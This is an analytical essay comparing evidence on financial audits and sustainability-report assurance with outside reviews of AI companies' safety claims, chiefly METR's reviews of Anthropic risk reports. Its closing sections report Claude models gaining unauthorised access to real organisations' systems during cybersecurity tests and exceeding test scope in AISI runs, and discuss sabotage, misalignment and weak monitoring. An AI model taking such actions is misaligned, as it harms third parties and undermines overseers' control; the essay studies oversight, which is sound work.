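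An audit can help analysts even if they never think about the auditor, because it can correct errors before the report is published. Analysts' silence about auditors on conference calls is therefore evidence that they don't adjust their trust in a report according to who audited it, but much weaker evidence that audits don't improve the report.

The collapse of Arthur Andersen made it possible to study the effect of trust in accounts separately from their content. Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had audited Enron, an energy company that had committed a huge accounting fraud. In January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. This gave readers reason to doubt the past accounts of Andersen's other clients, even though those accounts had not changed.

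Cahan, Zhang and Veenman (2011), in *Did the waste management audit failures signal lower firm-wide audit quality at Arthur Andersen?*, found no overall evidence that Andersen's audits of large and mid-sized US companies were worse than its main rivals' between 1992 and 2001. They did find signs that clients with a high risk of being sued had worse accounts from August 2000 to the end of 2001. For most clients, then, the scandal seems to have damaged Andersen's reputation more than it revealed bad audits.

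*Damaged auditor reputation and analysts' forecast revision frequency* (Cahan, Chaney and colleagues, 2013) examines how often analysts revised their forecasts, using US data from 1994 to 2002. The paper presents its results as evidence that perceived audit quality influences analysts' forecasts. But analysts can change how often they revise without changing how accurate they are, so the study doesn't establish whether losing trust in the auditor made forecasts worse.

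Investors seemed to react as well. *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell over the three days after the admission. *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal* (Nelson, Price and Rountree, 2008) argued that other bad news at the time may explain the fall. Because the admission affected thousands of companies in the same week, its effect is hard to separate from that of other events that week.

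Andersen's collapse also forced every client to find a new auditor, which removes the usual worry that companies switch because they have something to hide. Researchers disagree about whether the clients' accounts improved. In *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007) compared companies that followed their old Andersen team to a new firm with those that cut ties. Among companies with the most extreme accruals, where a new auditor had the most to correct, the researchers found no significant improvement for those that cut ties. Companies still chose which auditor to move to, however, and those with more conflict between managers and owners were more likely to cut ties.

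Research since 2024 does not seem to have resolved the dispute over forecasts, but it has added a complication. Cheng, Michas and Zhao (2025), in *Auditor Office Reputation Damage and Their Audit Clients' Voluntary Disclosures*, found that companies began publishing more of their own earnings forecasts if they stayed with a local audit office after its reputation suffered and their own accounts had not needed correcting. Companies that switched auditors showed no similar rise, according to CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?*. If companies make up for a doubtful auditor by disclosing more, analysts may forecast their earnings about as well as before, and a comparison of good and bad auditors will understate what the audit contributes.

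### Audit against no audit

Smaller private firms in the United States can usually choose whether to be audited, and their lenders see the accounts either way. *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing* (Minnis, 2011) used a large proprietary database of these firms and found that audited firms paid significantly less to borrow. Lenders also gave audited figures more weight when setting interest rates. Minnis attributed this to accruals, which predicted future cash flows better when audited.

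The study includes no forecasts that could be compared with outcomes, but its last two results come close to what the forecasting model requires. Audited accounts predicted cash flows better, which means the common information was more precise, and lenders relied on it more. The lower interest rate is less informative by itself, since firms that pay for an audit they don't need may be safer borrowers. Safety alone wouldn't explain why lenders' rates respond more strongly to these firms' accounts, but careful bookkeeping might, if careful firms are also the ones that buy audits.

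Cassar, in *Discussion of The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, notes that lenders to private firms have other sources of information, which may limit the role of auditors and accounts. Lenders' demand for audits also changes over time. Lisowsky, Minnis and Sutherland (2017), in *Economic Growth and Financial Statement Verification*, found that during the American housing boom, banks reduced their collection of audited accounts from construction firms nearly twice as fast as from firms in other industries. Perhaps the banks felt they knew enough, or competition for borrowers made them less demanding. Given the crash that followed, the second explanation seems at least as plausible.

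Lennox and Pittman linked companies' visible choice to be audited with higher credit ratings after the British rule change. The ratings were an agency's opinion of credit risk, and Lennox and Pittman did not test whether that opinion became more accurate.

In *Real effects of the audit choice*, Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) also used a natural experiment in which outside financiers could see whether a firm had chosen to be audited. Firms that chose an audit then borrowed and invested more, and their operating performance improved. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of finance and weaker for those with other ways to reassure lenders. These effects would follow from a signal that lenders found convincing, so they don't show how much the auditor's checking improved the accounts.

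CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015) describes a different source of variation, the PCAOB's inspections of foreign audit firms whose clients are registered in the United States. An inspection can make a company's accounts more credible without the company having asked for it, which avoids part of the selection problem. As its title indicates, companies raised more financing and invested more. Again, these outcomes aren't analysts' forecasts, and all the companies already had an audit.

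### What the audit caused

Nobody has assigned auditors to companies at random and then compared the forecasts. Controlling for size, industry and profitability removes some of the difference between companies that choose good auditors and companies that don't, but no database records how careful the managers are. Matching has the same limit. Cready notes that matching could even make the problem worse, because it discards companies too large or too small to have had a real choice of auditor and keeps those that did. Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of traits that stay fixed, but a company that appoints a more careful finance director may hire a better auditor in the same year.

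There is stronger causal evidence that outsiders respond to auditing than that it makes them more accurate. In the British case, opinions moved when the signal changed, even though the checking stayed the same. The best evidence on accuracy is indirect. Wu finds that weaker analysts gain most, and Minnis finds that audited accruals predict cash flows better than unaudited ones. Both findings most naturally suggest a modest causal benefit, but neither study rules out selection.

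The small difference between Big N and other auditors may also understate the value of having an audit at all. Both groups check accounts against established accounting rules, follow professional standards, and can be sued for negligence. Switching from a competent auditor to a slightly better one may therefore change little, even if going from no auditor to a competent one changes a lot. Most safety reports from AI companies have no auditor, so the second comparison is more relevant to them. The financial evidence on that comparison covers loans, ratings and investment, and no one has directly measured the effect on forecast error.

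## Does assurance of sustainability reports reduce error and disagreement?

Many companies publish sustainability reports that no outsider has checked, so researchers can compare assured reports with unassured ones, which they can rarely do with listed companies' accounts. Sustainability reports are also the closest precedent for an AI company's safety reports. They cover matters such as emissions and workplace injuries rather than money, most companies have published them by choice, and the standards for writing them are loose. Kimbrough and colleagues note that companies in the United States need not follow a common reporting standard or obtain assurance. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires assurance, but the research mostly covers earlier years.

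Older studies tend to call sustainability reports corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports, and newer ones call them ESG reports. Some studies measure errors and dispersion in analysts' earnings forecasts, while others measure how much rating agencies or fund managers disagree about a company. Only the forecast studies can provide evidence about accuracy, because a sustainability rating has no later outcome to compare it with.

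### Publishing a report without assurance

*Nonfinancial Disclosure and Analyst Forecast Accuracy* (Dhaliwal, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2012) compared companies in 31 countries that did and did not publish a separate CSR report. Analysts forecast earnings more accurately for the companies that did. The link was stronger in countries where social performance is more likely to affect profits, and for companies with opaque financial accounts. We would expect both patterns if analysts were using the reports, because the reports would help them most when the contents are relevant to profits and when the accounts reveal little.

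Dal Maso and Rees (2016), in a paper also called *Nonfinancial Disclosure and Analyst Forecast Accuracy*, point out that the United States was the only one of the 31 countries where companies with a CSR report had larger forecast errors, though the difference was not statistically significant. American companies made up 40% of the sample. Dhaliwal and colleagues observed that few American companies published CSR reports in those years, and that the reports were fairly short and rarely independently assured.

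Dal Maso and Rees looked at the American case again, using up to 2,725 company-years from 2003 to 2009. They matched companies that disclosed their carbon emissions with similar companies that didn't. Analysts' forecasts for the companies that disclosed were more accurate, less biased and less dispersed at one, two and three years ahead. The links between general CSR reports and these forecast measures were weak and unstable.

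One reason may be that emissions affect a company's costs more directly than most of the information in a CSR report. Dal Maso and Rees cite data showing that brokers using Bloomberg's financial terminals were about ten times as likely to look at carbon disclosures as at other CSR information. The format may also matter. Many companies report emissions through CDP, an organisation that sends them a long list of explicit questions and grades the answers, whereas companies choose what to put in their own CSR reports. Dal Maso and Rees concede that companies willing to disclose emissions may simply be the ones with better financial disclosure, and matching can't rule that out.

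### Companies that bought assurance

The main study of assurance and forecasts is *Understanding and Contributing to the Enigma of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Assurance* (Casey and Grenier, 2015). It examined which US companies bought assurance and how the capital market responded. The sample was 2,649 CSR reports from 1993 to 2010, only 230 of which had independent assurance, according to *Voluntary Assurance of Voluntary CSR Disclosure*.

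In the United States, finance companies and utilities were no more likely than other companies to buy assurance, although they face large social and environmental risks and their counterparts abroad buy it more often. Companies with heavy debts were less likely to buy it. Casey and Grenier suggest that regulators and banks already watch these companies closely, which reduces demand for another check.

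They found that assurance was associated with smaller forecast errors, lower forecast dispersion and a lower cost of equity capital (the return shareholders require). The reductions in dispersion and cost of capital were significantly larger when an accounting firm provided the assurance. In the abstract, they do not claim this advantage for forecast error.

In Journal of Accountancy's *Save money by having your sustainability report assured* (2018), the two researchers extended the data to 2014 and gave the sizes of the effects. The sample grew to 4,164 reports, but the assured share stayed at 8.7%. The figures for forecasts compare companies buying assurance for the first time from the two types of provider:

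| Change after first-time assurance | Accounting firm | Other provider |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | −12.3% | −9.6% |
| Forecast dispersion | −2.1% | −0.6% |

If these changes are proportional, error fell by about a tenth while dispersion hardly moved. In the forecasting model, a more precise shared report would instead cut dispersion proportionally more than error. Assurance could still produce the observed pattern by removing a slant from the report or by giving analysts more material to draw their own insights from. But anything else that made these companies' earnings steadier in those years would produce much the same pattern.

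The cost of capital fell by 0.7% at companies that obtained assurance and barely changed at the others. The wording could mean 0.7 percentage points, which would be a lot, or 0.7% of the original cost, which would be very little. Casey and Grenier estimated the cost of capital from models that use analysts' earnings forecasts. If analysts become less optimistic while the share price stays the same, such a model will show a lower cost of capital even if shareholders still require the same return. The result is therefore not independent of the results on forecasts.

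The sample behind these comparisons is small. Casey and Grenier counted 74 first-time engagements when they compared the benefits of assurance with its cost. Accounting firms assured 22.6% of assured reports, so they did about 17 of the 74 if their share of first-time engagements was the same. A few companies with unusual years could shift the average of a group that small.

The cost comparison assumes a fee of 5% or 10% of the company's financial audit fee, a range that came from one partner at a Big Four firm. Assurance paid for itself at 52 companies with the 5% fee and at 41, or 55% of the total, with the 10% fee. But a company's cost of capital changes every year for many reasons, and about half of companies might see it fall by chance, which isn't much less than 55%.

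Then there is the question of who buys assurance, and from whom. Large, international companies buy more of it, as do those with a strong reputation for sustainability. Companies with poor sustainability performance also buy more, but tend to hire consultants rather than accountants. Casey and Grenier suspect that accounting firms don't want to be associated with them. If so, some of the advantage of accounting firms may come from their choice of clients. (Journal of Accountancy is a magazine for accountants, and the article encourages accounting firms to use the findings in their advertising.)

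An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who sees an assured report. Pflugrath, Roebuck and Simnett (2011) tested how assurance and the assurer's profession affect how credible financial analysts find CSR information. That design can show whether assurance changes how much analysts trust a report, but not whether any extra trust improves their forecasts.

### Rating agencies and fund managers

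Agencies that sell sustainability ratings to investors often rate the same company very differently. Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does Voluntary ESG Reporting Resolve Disagreement among ESG Rating Agencies?*, found that agencies disagreed less about US companies that chose to publish an ESG report. The link was stronger when a third party, especially an accounting firm, had attested to the report. It was also stronger when the company followed Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards at an advanced level. Disagreement was lower for longer reports and higher for those with a more positive tone.

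Reporting on environmental and social matters was associated with less disagreement about those matters, but reporting on corporate governance had no association with disagreement about governance. In *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same researchers suggest that American companies already have to disclose so much about their governance in official filings that a voluntary report adds little.

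Arena, Azzone and Piantoni (2025), in *ESG Rating Disagreement and Sustainability Reporting*, studied five leading agencies' ratings of large European and American companies. The agencies disagreed less about companies with assured reports, but adopting a reporting standard made no difference. The second result seems to conflict with Kimbrough and colleagues, who found that following the GRI standards at an advanced level helped. Both findings could be right, because a company can adopt a standard and follow only the easier parts of it.

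Why assurance would help is less obvious, since an assurer doesn't decide how much weight injuries should get relative to emissions. It may help because rating agencies differ in how much they trust a company's figures. If one agency accepts an unassured injury rate and another replaces it with an industry average, their ratings can differ even if they agree on what a good rate is. Assurance would give both a reason to use the company's own figure.

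Kimbrough and colleagues (2025) measured disagreement among actively managed funds that say they consider ESG information. They compared each fund's holdings with a benchmark index. If a company makes up 1% of the index, a manager who likes it might put 2% of the fund into it, and one who doesn't might put in nothing. A wider spread in these departures from the index means more disagreement. Disagreement was lower for companies that published ESG reports, and the reduction was larger when an accounting firm had assured the report.

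The study tested whether reporting caused the agreement by using a 2018 letter to chief executives from BlackRock, a large asset manager, which put pressure on the companies it held to publish ESG reports. Disagreement fell at companies that started reporting under this pressure, relative to a comparison group. This is fairly good evidence about the effect of reporting, but not of assurance, because the letter did not determine which companies had their reports assured.

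In the same paper, reports with more images also reduced disagreement more. Images may make a report easier to read, as the researchers argue, but they don't make its contents more accurate, so we should be cautious about treating agreement as a benefit.

### More disclosure can widen disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found instead that the more a company disclosed, the more MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics disagreed about its rating. They measured disclosure with Bloomberg's score for how much ESG information a company publishes. Their sample covered 30,700 company-years from 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016.

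Their explanation is that agencies follow similar rules of thumb when a company discloses nothing, but have no shared rules for judging what it does disclose. If a company says nothing about an issue that matters in its industry, all the agencies are likely to mark it down. If few companies in the industry report on the issue, the agencies are likely to give the company the industry's average score. In both cases, their ratings end up similar. Once the company publishes, say, its rate of injuries that kept people off work, each agency has to decide for itself whether that rate is good. Kim and Verrecchia's later theory, in which people interpret the same disclosure differently, would predict something similar.

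The details mostly support this account. Environmental and social ratings drove the result, while governance ratings contributed little. Investors and regulators have debated good governance for decades and written codes that many of them accept, so rating agencies have a standard for judging a company's governance. The version published in 2022 also reports that disclosure widened disagreement more for outcomes, such as injury rates, than for inputs, such as policies. This fits too, because it takes less judgment to determine whether a company has a safety policy than whether its injury rate is acceptable.

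Christensen and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that companies which disclose a lot are simply harder to rate. The result held when they compared each company with itself over time. It also held when countries and stock exchanges made ESG disclosure compulsory, which they did in different years. Raters' disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to their disagreement about others. More disclosure also made a company more likely to be among the tenth that raters disagreed about most, so the effect isn't confined to small differences that an investor could ignore.

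Other studies find little or no effect. *Corporate social responsibility disclosure level, external assurance and cost of equity capital* (2018) compared matched reports written under GRI guidelines and found no overall difference in the cost of equity between companies that disclosed more and those that disclosed less. Wang, Bams and Jiao (2025), in *Is ESG Assurance a Genuine Signal of Sustainability?*, found that European companies with assured reports had more institutional investors, but those investors did not own a significantly larger share of the company. They cite an American study by Gipper and others that found the same pattern.

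### Why the results conflict

Christensen and colleagues did not study assurance, so their result is compatible with Arena and colleagues'. A company could widen disagreement by publishing more figures and then narrow it by having someone check them. Christensen and colleagues' result on disclosure does conflict with that of Kimbrough and colleagues' 2024 paper.

Mandatory reporting might explain this. The American reports were voluntary, and a company that wants to be understood may explain its figures better than one that is complying with a rule. But Christensen and colleagues also found the effect in their wider sample, which included much voluntary disclosure. And fund managers came to agree more about companies that reported under pressure from BlackRock, even though that reporting was not entirely voluntary.

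The difference between inputs and outcomes is a more promising explanation for the conflicting results. Voluntary American reports could reduce disagreement between ratings if they consist mainly of policies and explanations, while the figures that raise a company's Bloomberg score could increase it. Nobody has tested this on both sets of data. Topic alone can't explain the conflict, because the two teams found opposite effects for the same environmental and social topics.

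The choice of agencies could also matter. Christensen and colleagues used three, while a 2019 working paper by three of the four researchers behind the 2024 study used two. With two agencies, the measure of disagreement is the gap between two scores, so if one agency changes its method, the gap changes for every company it rates. This is a reason to trust studies with more agencies, such as Arena and colleagues', but it doesn't explain why the effect of disclosure would change direction.

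Self-selection is the hardest explanation to rule out. Christensen and colleagues found that agencies disagree most about companies with low average ratings, next most about those with high ratings, and least about those in the middle. So if the companies that report have different average ratings from those that don't, a study could find a difference in disagreement that the reports did not cause.

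The same problem affects the comparison between accounting firms and other assurers. According to Casey and Grenier, poor performers tend to hire consultants. If agencies disagree most about poor performers, they will disagree more about companies that hired consultants, even if the consultants' work is as good as the accounting firms'. Researchers can control for average ratings, but those are an imperfect measure of performance, particularly when the agencies disagree.

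Compulsory disclosure is the best available test of how disclosure affects ratings, because governments and exchanges decided which companies had to report. I therefore give somewhat more weight to the finding that disclosure widens disagreement, at least where raters don't agree on what good performance is. In *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, Kimbrough, Wang and colleagues reviewed 51 papers from 2002 to 2024 and concluded that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on the kind of disclosure and the institutions around it. The same four researchers wrote the 2024 study, so the review isn't independent of it, but its conclusion allows for both results.

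The studies of raters and fund managers all point towards less disagreement when reports are assured. Their tests are all weaker than the one for compulsory disclosure, because the companies chose whether to buy assurance.

### Which items the assurer checked

Assurance rarely covers a whole ESG report. The company usually chooses which figures the assurer checks, and it can choose ones that hardly matter. Wang and colleagues collected the assurance reports of 598 large European companies from 2017 to 2022 and listed the items each report covered. They then classified the items as material or immaterial using a guide from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which identifies the issues likely to affect companies' finances in each of 77 industries. "Material" here refers to a topic's importance to an industry, not the size of a misstatement.

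For each company they calculated two ratios:

$$R_m = \frac{\text{material items assured}}{\text{all material items}} \qquad\qquad R_i = \frac{\text{immaterial items assured}}{\text{all immaterial items}}$$

About 71% of the company-years had some assurance, far more than in the American data. But the average material ratio among the assured company-years was only 0.39, and in at least a quarter of them the assurer had checked no material items. An investor who saw only that a report was "assured" could not have known how many material items had been checked, if any.

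With other traits held constant, companies that had all their material items assured filed nearly five times as many environmental patents as those that had none assured. Companies that had all their immaterial items assured filed about half as many as those that had none assured. Companies with a larger share of their immaterial items assured also used more energy and water and produced more waste. The researchers see this as a sign of greenwashing, in which a company buys assurance on minor matters to look responsible.

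Some of their claims go further than their results. They say in the abstract that material assurance is linked to lower resource use, but in their regressions the links with energy, water and waste are nearly all too weak to distinguish from zero. The counts of assured and disclosed items also don't always match. The largest immaterial ratio is 3, which is impossible if the ratio is a share of all immaterial items.

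Wang and colleagues' most relevant finding is that analysts' earnings forecasts were significantly more accurate for companies with assurance, but that neither ratio had a significant effect. They conclude that analysts notice whether a report has assurance but pay little attention to what the assurer checked.

Assurance may not be the reason for the better forecasts. The companies that had it were larger and older than those without it, and may be more predictable in ways that the controls for size and age miss. Companies also buy assurance for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Wang and colleagues cite research in which peer pressure was a main reason for American companies to buy it, and other research in which companies spent more on it after a scandal. If the checking itself improved forecasts, then checking financially important items should have improved them most. The estimates lean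 that way but aren't statistically significant, so such an effect may exist, but the data don't clearly show it.

An AI company could likewise have its auditor confirm how many tests it ran and when, but not the judgment that a model falls below a dangerous threshold. The European analysts' behaviour suggests that insurers might not notice the omission.

### Earnings and harm

All the forecasts in these studies are of earnings. Suppose an assurer finds that a factory releases twice as much of a toxic chemical as its owner reported. If a fine is likely, analysts will lower their earnings forecasts, which will probably become more accurate. If the release is legal and the neighbours can't sue, the finding may not change the forecasts at all, though it matters a great deal to the neighbours. Dal Maso and Rees acknowledge that their results reflect how useful disclosures are for financial decisions.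 None of the studies asked analysts to predict injuries, spills or emissions and then compared the predictions with what happened.

Assurance is also a poor sign that a company does little harm. In Wang and colleagues' data, companies with assurance typically emitted about twice as much carbon dioxide per euro of assets as those without. The gap shrinks to about 12% after controlling for industry, size and other traits, and disappears once the model includes the material and immaterial ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies with poor environmental records may buy assurance to manage the risk to their reputation.

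These are the main studies, with the outcome each one measured:

| Study | Companies and years | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhaliwal and colleagues | 31 countries, 1994–2007 | CSR report or none | Smaller earnings forecast errors, except in the US |
| Dal Maso and Rees | US, 2003–2009 | Carbon disclosure or none | Smaller errors and less dispersion |
| Casey and Grenier | US, 1993–2010 | Assured or unassured | Smaller errors, less dispersion, lower cost of capital |
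| Christensen and colleagues | 5,637 companies, 2004–2016 | More or less disclosure | More disagreement among three rating agencies |
| Kimbrough and colleagues, 2024 | US | ESG report or none | Less disagreement among agencies, especially with assurance |
| Kimbrough and colleagues, 2025 | Holdings of ESG funds | ESG report or none | Less disagreement among fund managers, especially with assurance |
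| Arena and colleagues | Large European and US companies | Assured or unassured | Less disagreement among five agencies |
| Wang and colleagues | 598 European companies, 2017–2022 | Assured or unassured, and which items | Smaller errors with assurance, no clear effect of which items |

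## What have outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims found so far?

AI companies do most of the testing in their safety reports themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to whoever ran them and finds that 68% were internal. There are few outside evaluators, and they work for multiple developers and in some cases receive money from them.

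OpenAI describes three kinds of outside work on its models. Independent evaluators test for dangerous abilities, methodology reviewers examine how OpenAI runs and interprets its own tests, and subject experts try the model on tasks from their fields. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) presents third-party results as additional evidence for the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. None of these outsiders is responsible for reading the finished safety report and judging whether it is correct.

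METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims at least five times since October 2025, usually covering one section of a report or one kind of risk. These reviews are AI's closest equivalent to an auditor's opinion.

### "Low" risk from misalignment

Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report on August 14, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its most capable models at the time were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

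Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that estimate with eight numbered claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic also claims that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment (present in all situations) that it doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It thinks its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown. The company also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

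Someone who read only this would think that three things guarded against a catastrophe: the models were too weak to do great harm in secret, they probably would not try to, and monitoring would probably catch them if they did.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

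This matters most for the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable enough, misaligned and able to get past the safeguards. To use invented numbers, a trusting reader might put these probabilities at 1%, 10% and 10%, which multiply to 0.01%. A sceptic who puts the last two at 50% each gets 0.25%. Both might call their estimates low. If a stronger model raises the first probability to 50%, the trusting reader's estimate rises to 0.5% and the sceptic's to 12.5%. An insurer that took METR's agreement as simple confirmation would have missed a reason to expect its own estimate to go out of date quickly.

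The reviewers also read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which the public could not see. Examples that the company had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the forecasting model's terms, the public report was biased, at least on this point, and every outsider who relied on it would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. The review disclosed the direction of the bias but not the examples, so readers have to guess how much to adjust their estimates.

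The internal report was also the reviewers' only source, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe the work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication, making only minor edits after Anthropic's comments. Anthropic allowed such a critical review to be published, which is some evidence that it doesn't use its veto to suppress criticism. But outsiders can't tell how many reviews a company with a veto has blocked.

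### How the earlier reviews compare

METR seems to have had more access for its first review than for the one in October 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here meant a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and Anthropic's internal review of it, got written answers to questions and interviewed staff, and it agreed with the report's conclusion.

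In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR also used its own evidence, including its measurement of how long a software task the model could complete and early results from tests it had not yet released. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

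The next review, by METR, was harsher. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and noted that its own past research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research a great deal without automating all of it.

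METR also found a clear error. Anthropic had counted one person's blank answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. METR published a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, but it recommended reading the first, which assessed the report as METR had received it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it wrote that it probably would have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. More evidence had come in since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them.

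METR assessed both whether the risk was low, which is mostly what an insurer wants to know, and the company's account of that risk, which is the subject of an assurance practitioner's conclusion. Its two answers differed, so "agree" or "disagree" alone would have left one of them out.

| METR review | Anthropic's claim | What METR had to work with | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, interviews | Agreed |
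| March 2026 | Sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | Five withheld passages, over two dozen answers, METR's own tests | Evidence generally clearly represented |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research, Opus 4.6 or weaker | Non-public materials, METR's own tests | Agreed, but the report's evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low misalignment risk, models up to July 15 | Internal version of the report only | Agreed as a best guess, but the report was far from ruling out misalignment |
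| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, models up to July 15 | Private report, other internal data, about 15 interviews | Agreed, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

### More access, less published evidence

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic also provided work computers and office space, and it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. METR had agreed to its October review before this announcement, so the earlier terms applied to that review.

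METR published the first results of closer access on November 5. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

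In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which gave readers little indication of how close the figure was to 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

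An outsider could easily have read "not yet by a factor of 2" as meaning 1.3 or 1.5. Anthropic's wording was technically consistent with its estimate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the estimate was to 2, or how unsure the company was about which side of 2 the true figure fell on. The review made those details available to everyone.

METR's own estimate is much less precise than a figure like 1.97. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that this drop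 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

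Closer access gave outsiders a better-informed opinion that they were less able to check. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but people who rely on an audit know roughly what the auditor had to do, and can sue or complain to a regulator if the auditor didn't do it. Readers of METR's assessment have to rely much more on METR's reputation. That is a serious problem when the evidence is ambiguous, because another competent reviewer could have read the same files and arrived at 1.4.

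Outside reviews can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report assessed the risk of agents escaping their developers' control, which may have required fewer commercial secrets than assessing the pace of research did.

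METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report also leave out the section on chemical and biological weapons. In that section, Anthropic disclosed that 133 million contractor chats over eleven months had not gone through its filters against help with biological weapons. The Next Web considered this the report's most serious disclosure. A reader who heard that "METR reviewed the risk report" could make the same mistake as the European analysts who noticed that a report had been assured but not how much of it the assurance covered.

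### An error found while preparing for a reviewer

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts.

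In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, scanned them for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

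Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was getting files ready for an outsider, so a count of METR's findings would leave it out. Accounting researchers have trouble separating this effect of outside review from the tendency of careful companies to hire good auditors. The sequence of events makes the cause fairly clear here, but this is only one case, and Anthropic might have found the missing transcripts anyway.

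### Tests of the models themselves

Outside testers can reveal behaviour that a review of documents would not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. AISI published its findings on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report on AISI's website.

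Nine in 43 is about 21%, but it isn't the chance that an ordinary customer's model will do the same. A model with its safeguards on, or with no internet connection, might never do it. An insurer would need to know how the test conditions compare with those of the customers it covers.

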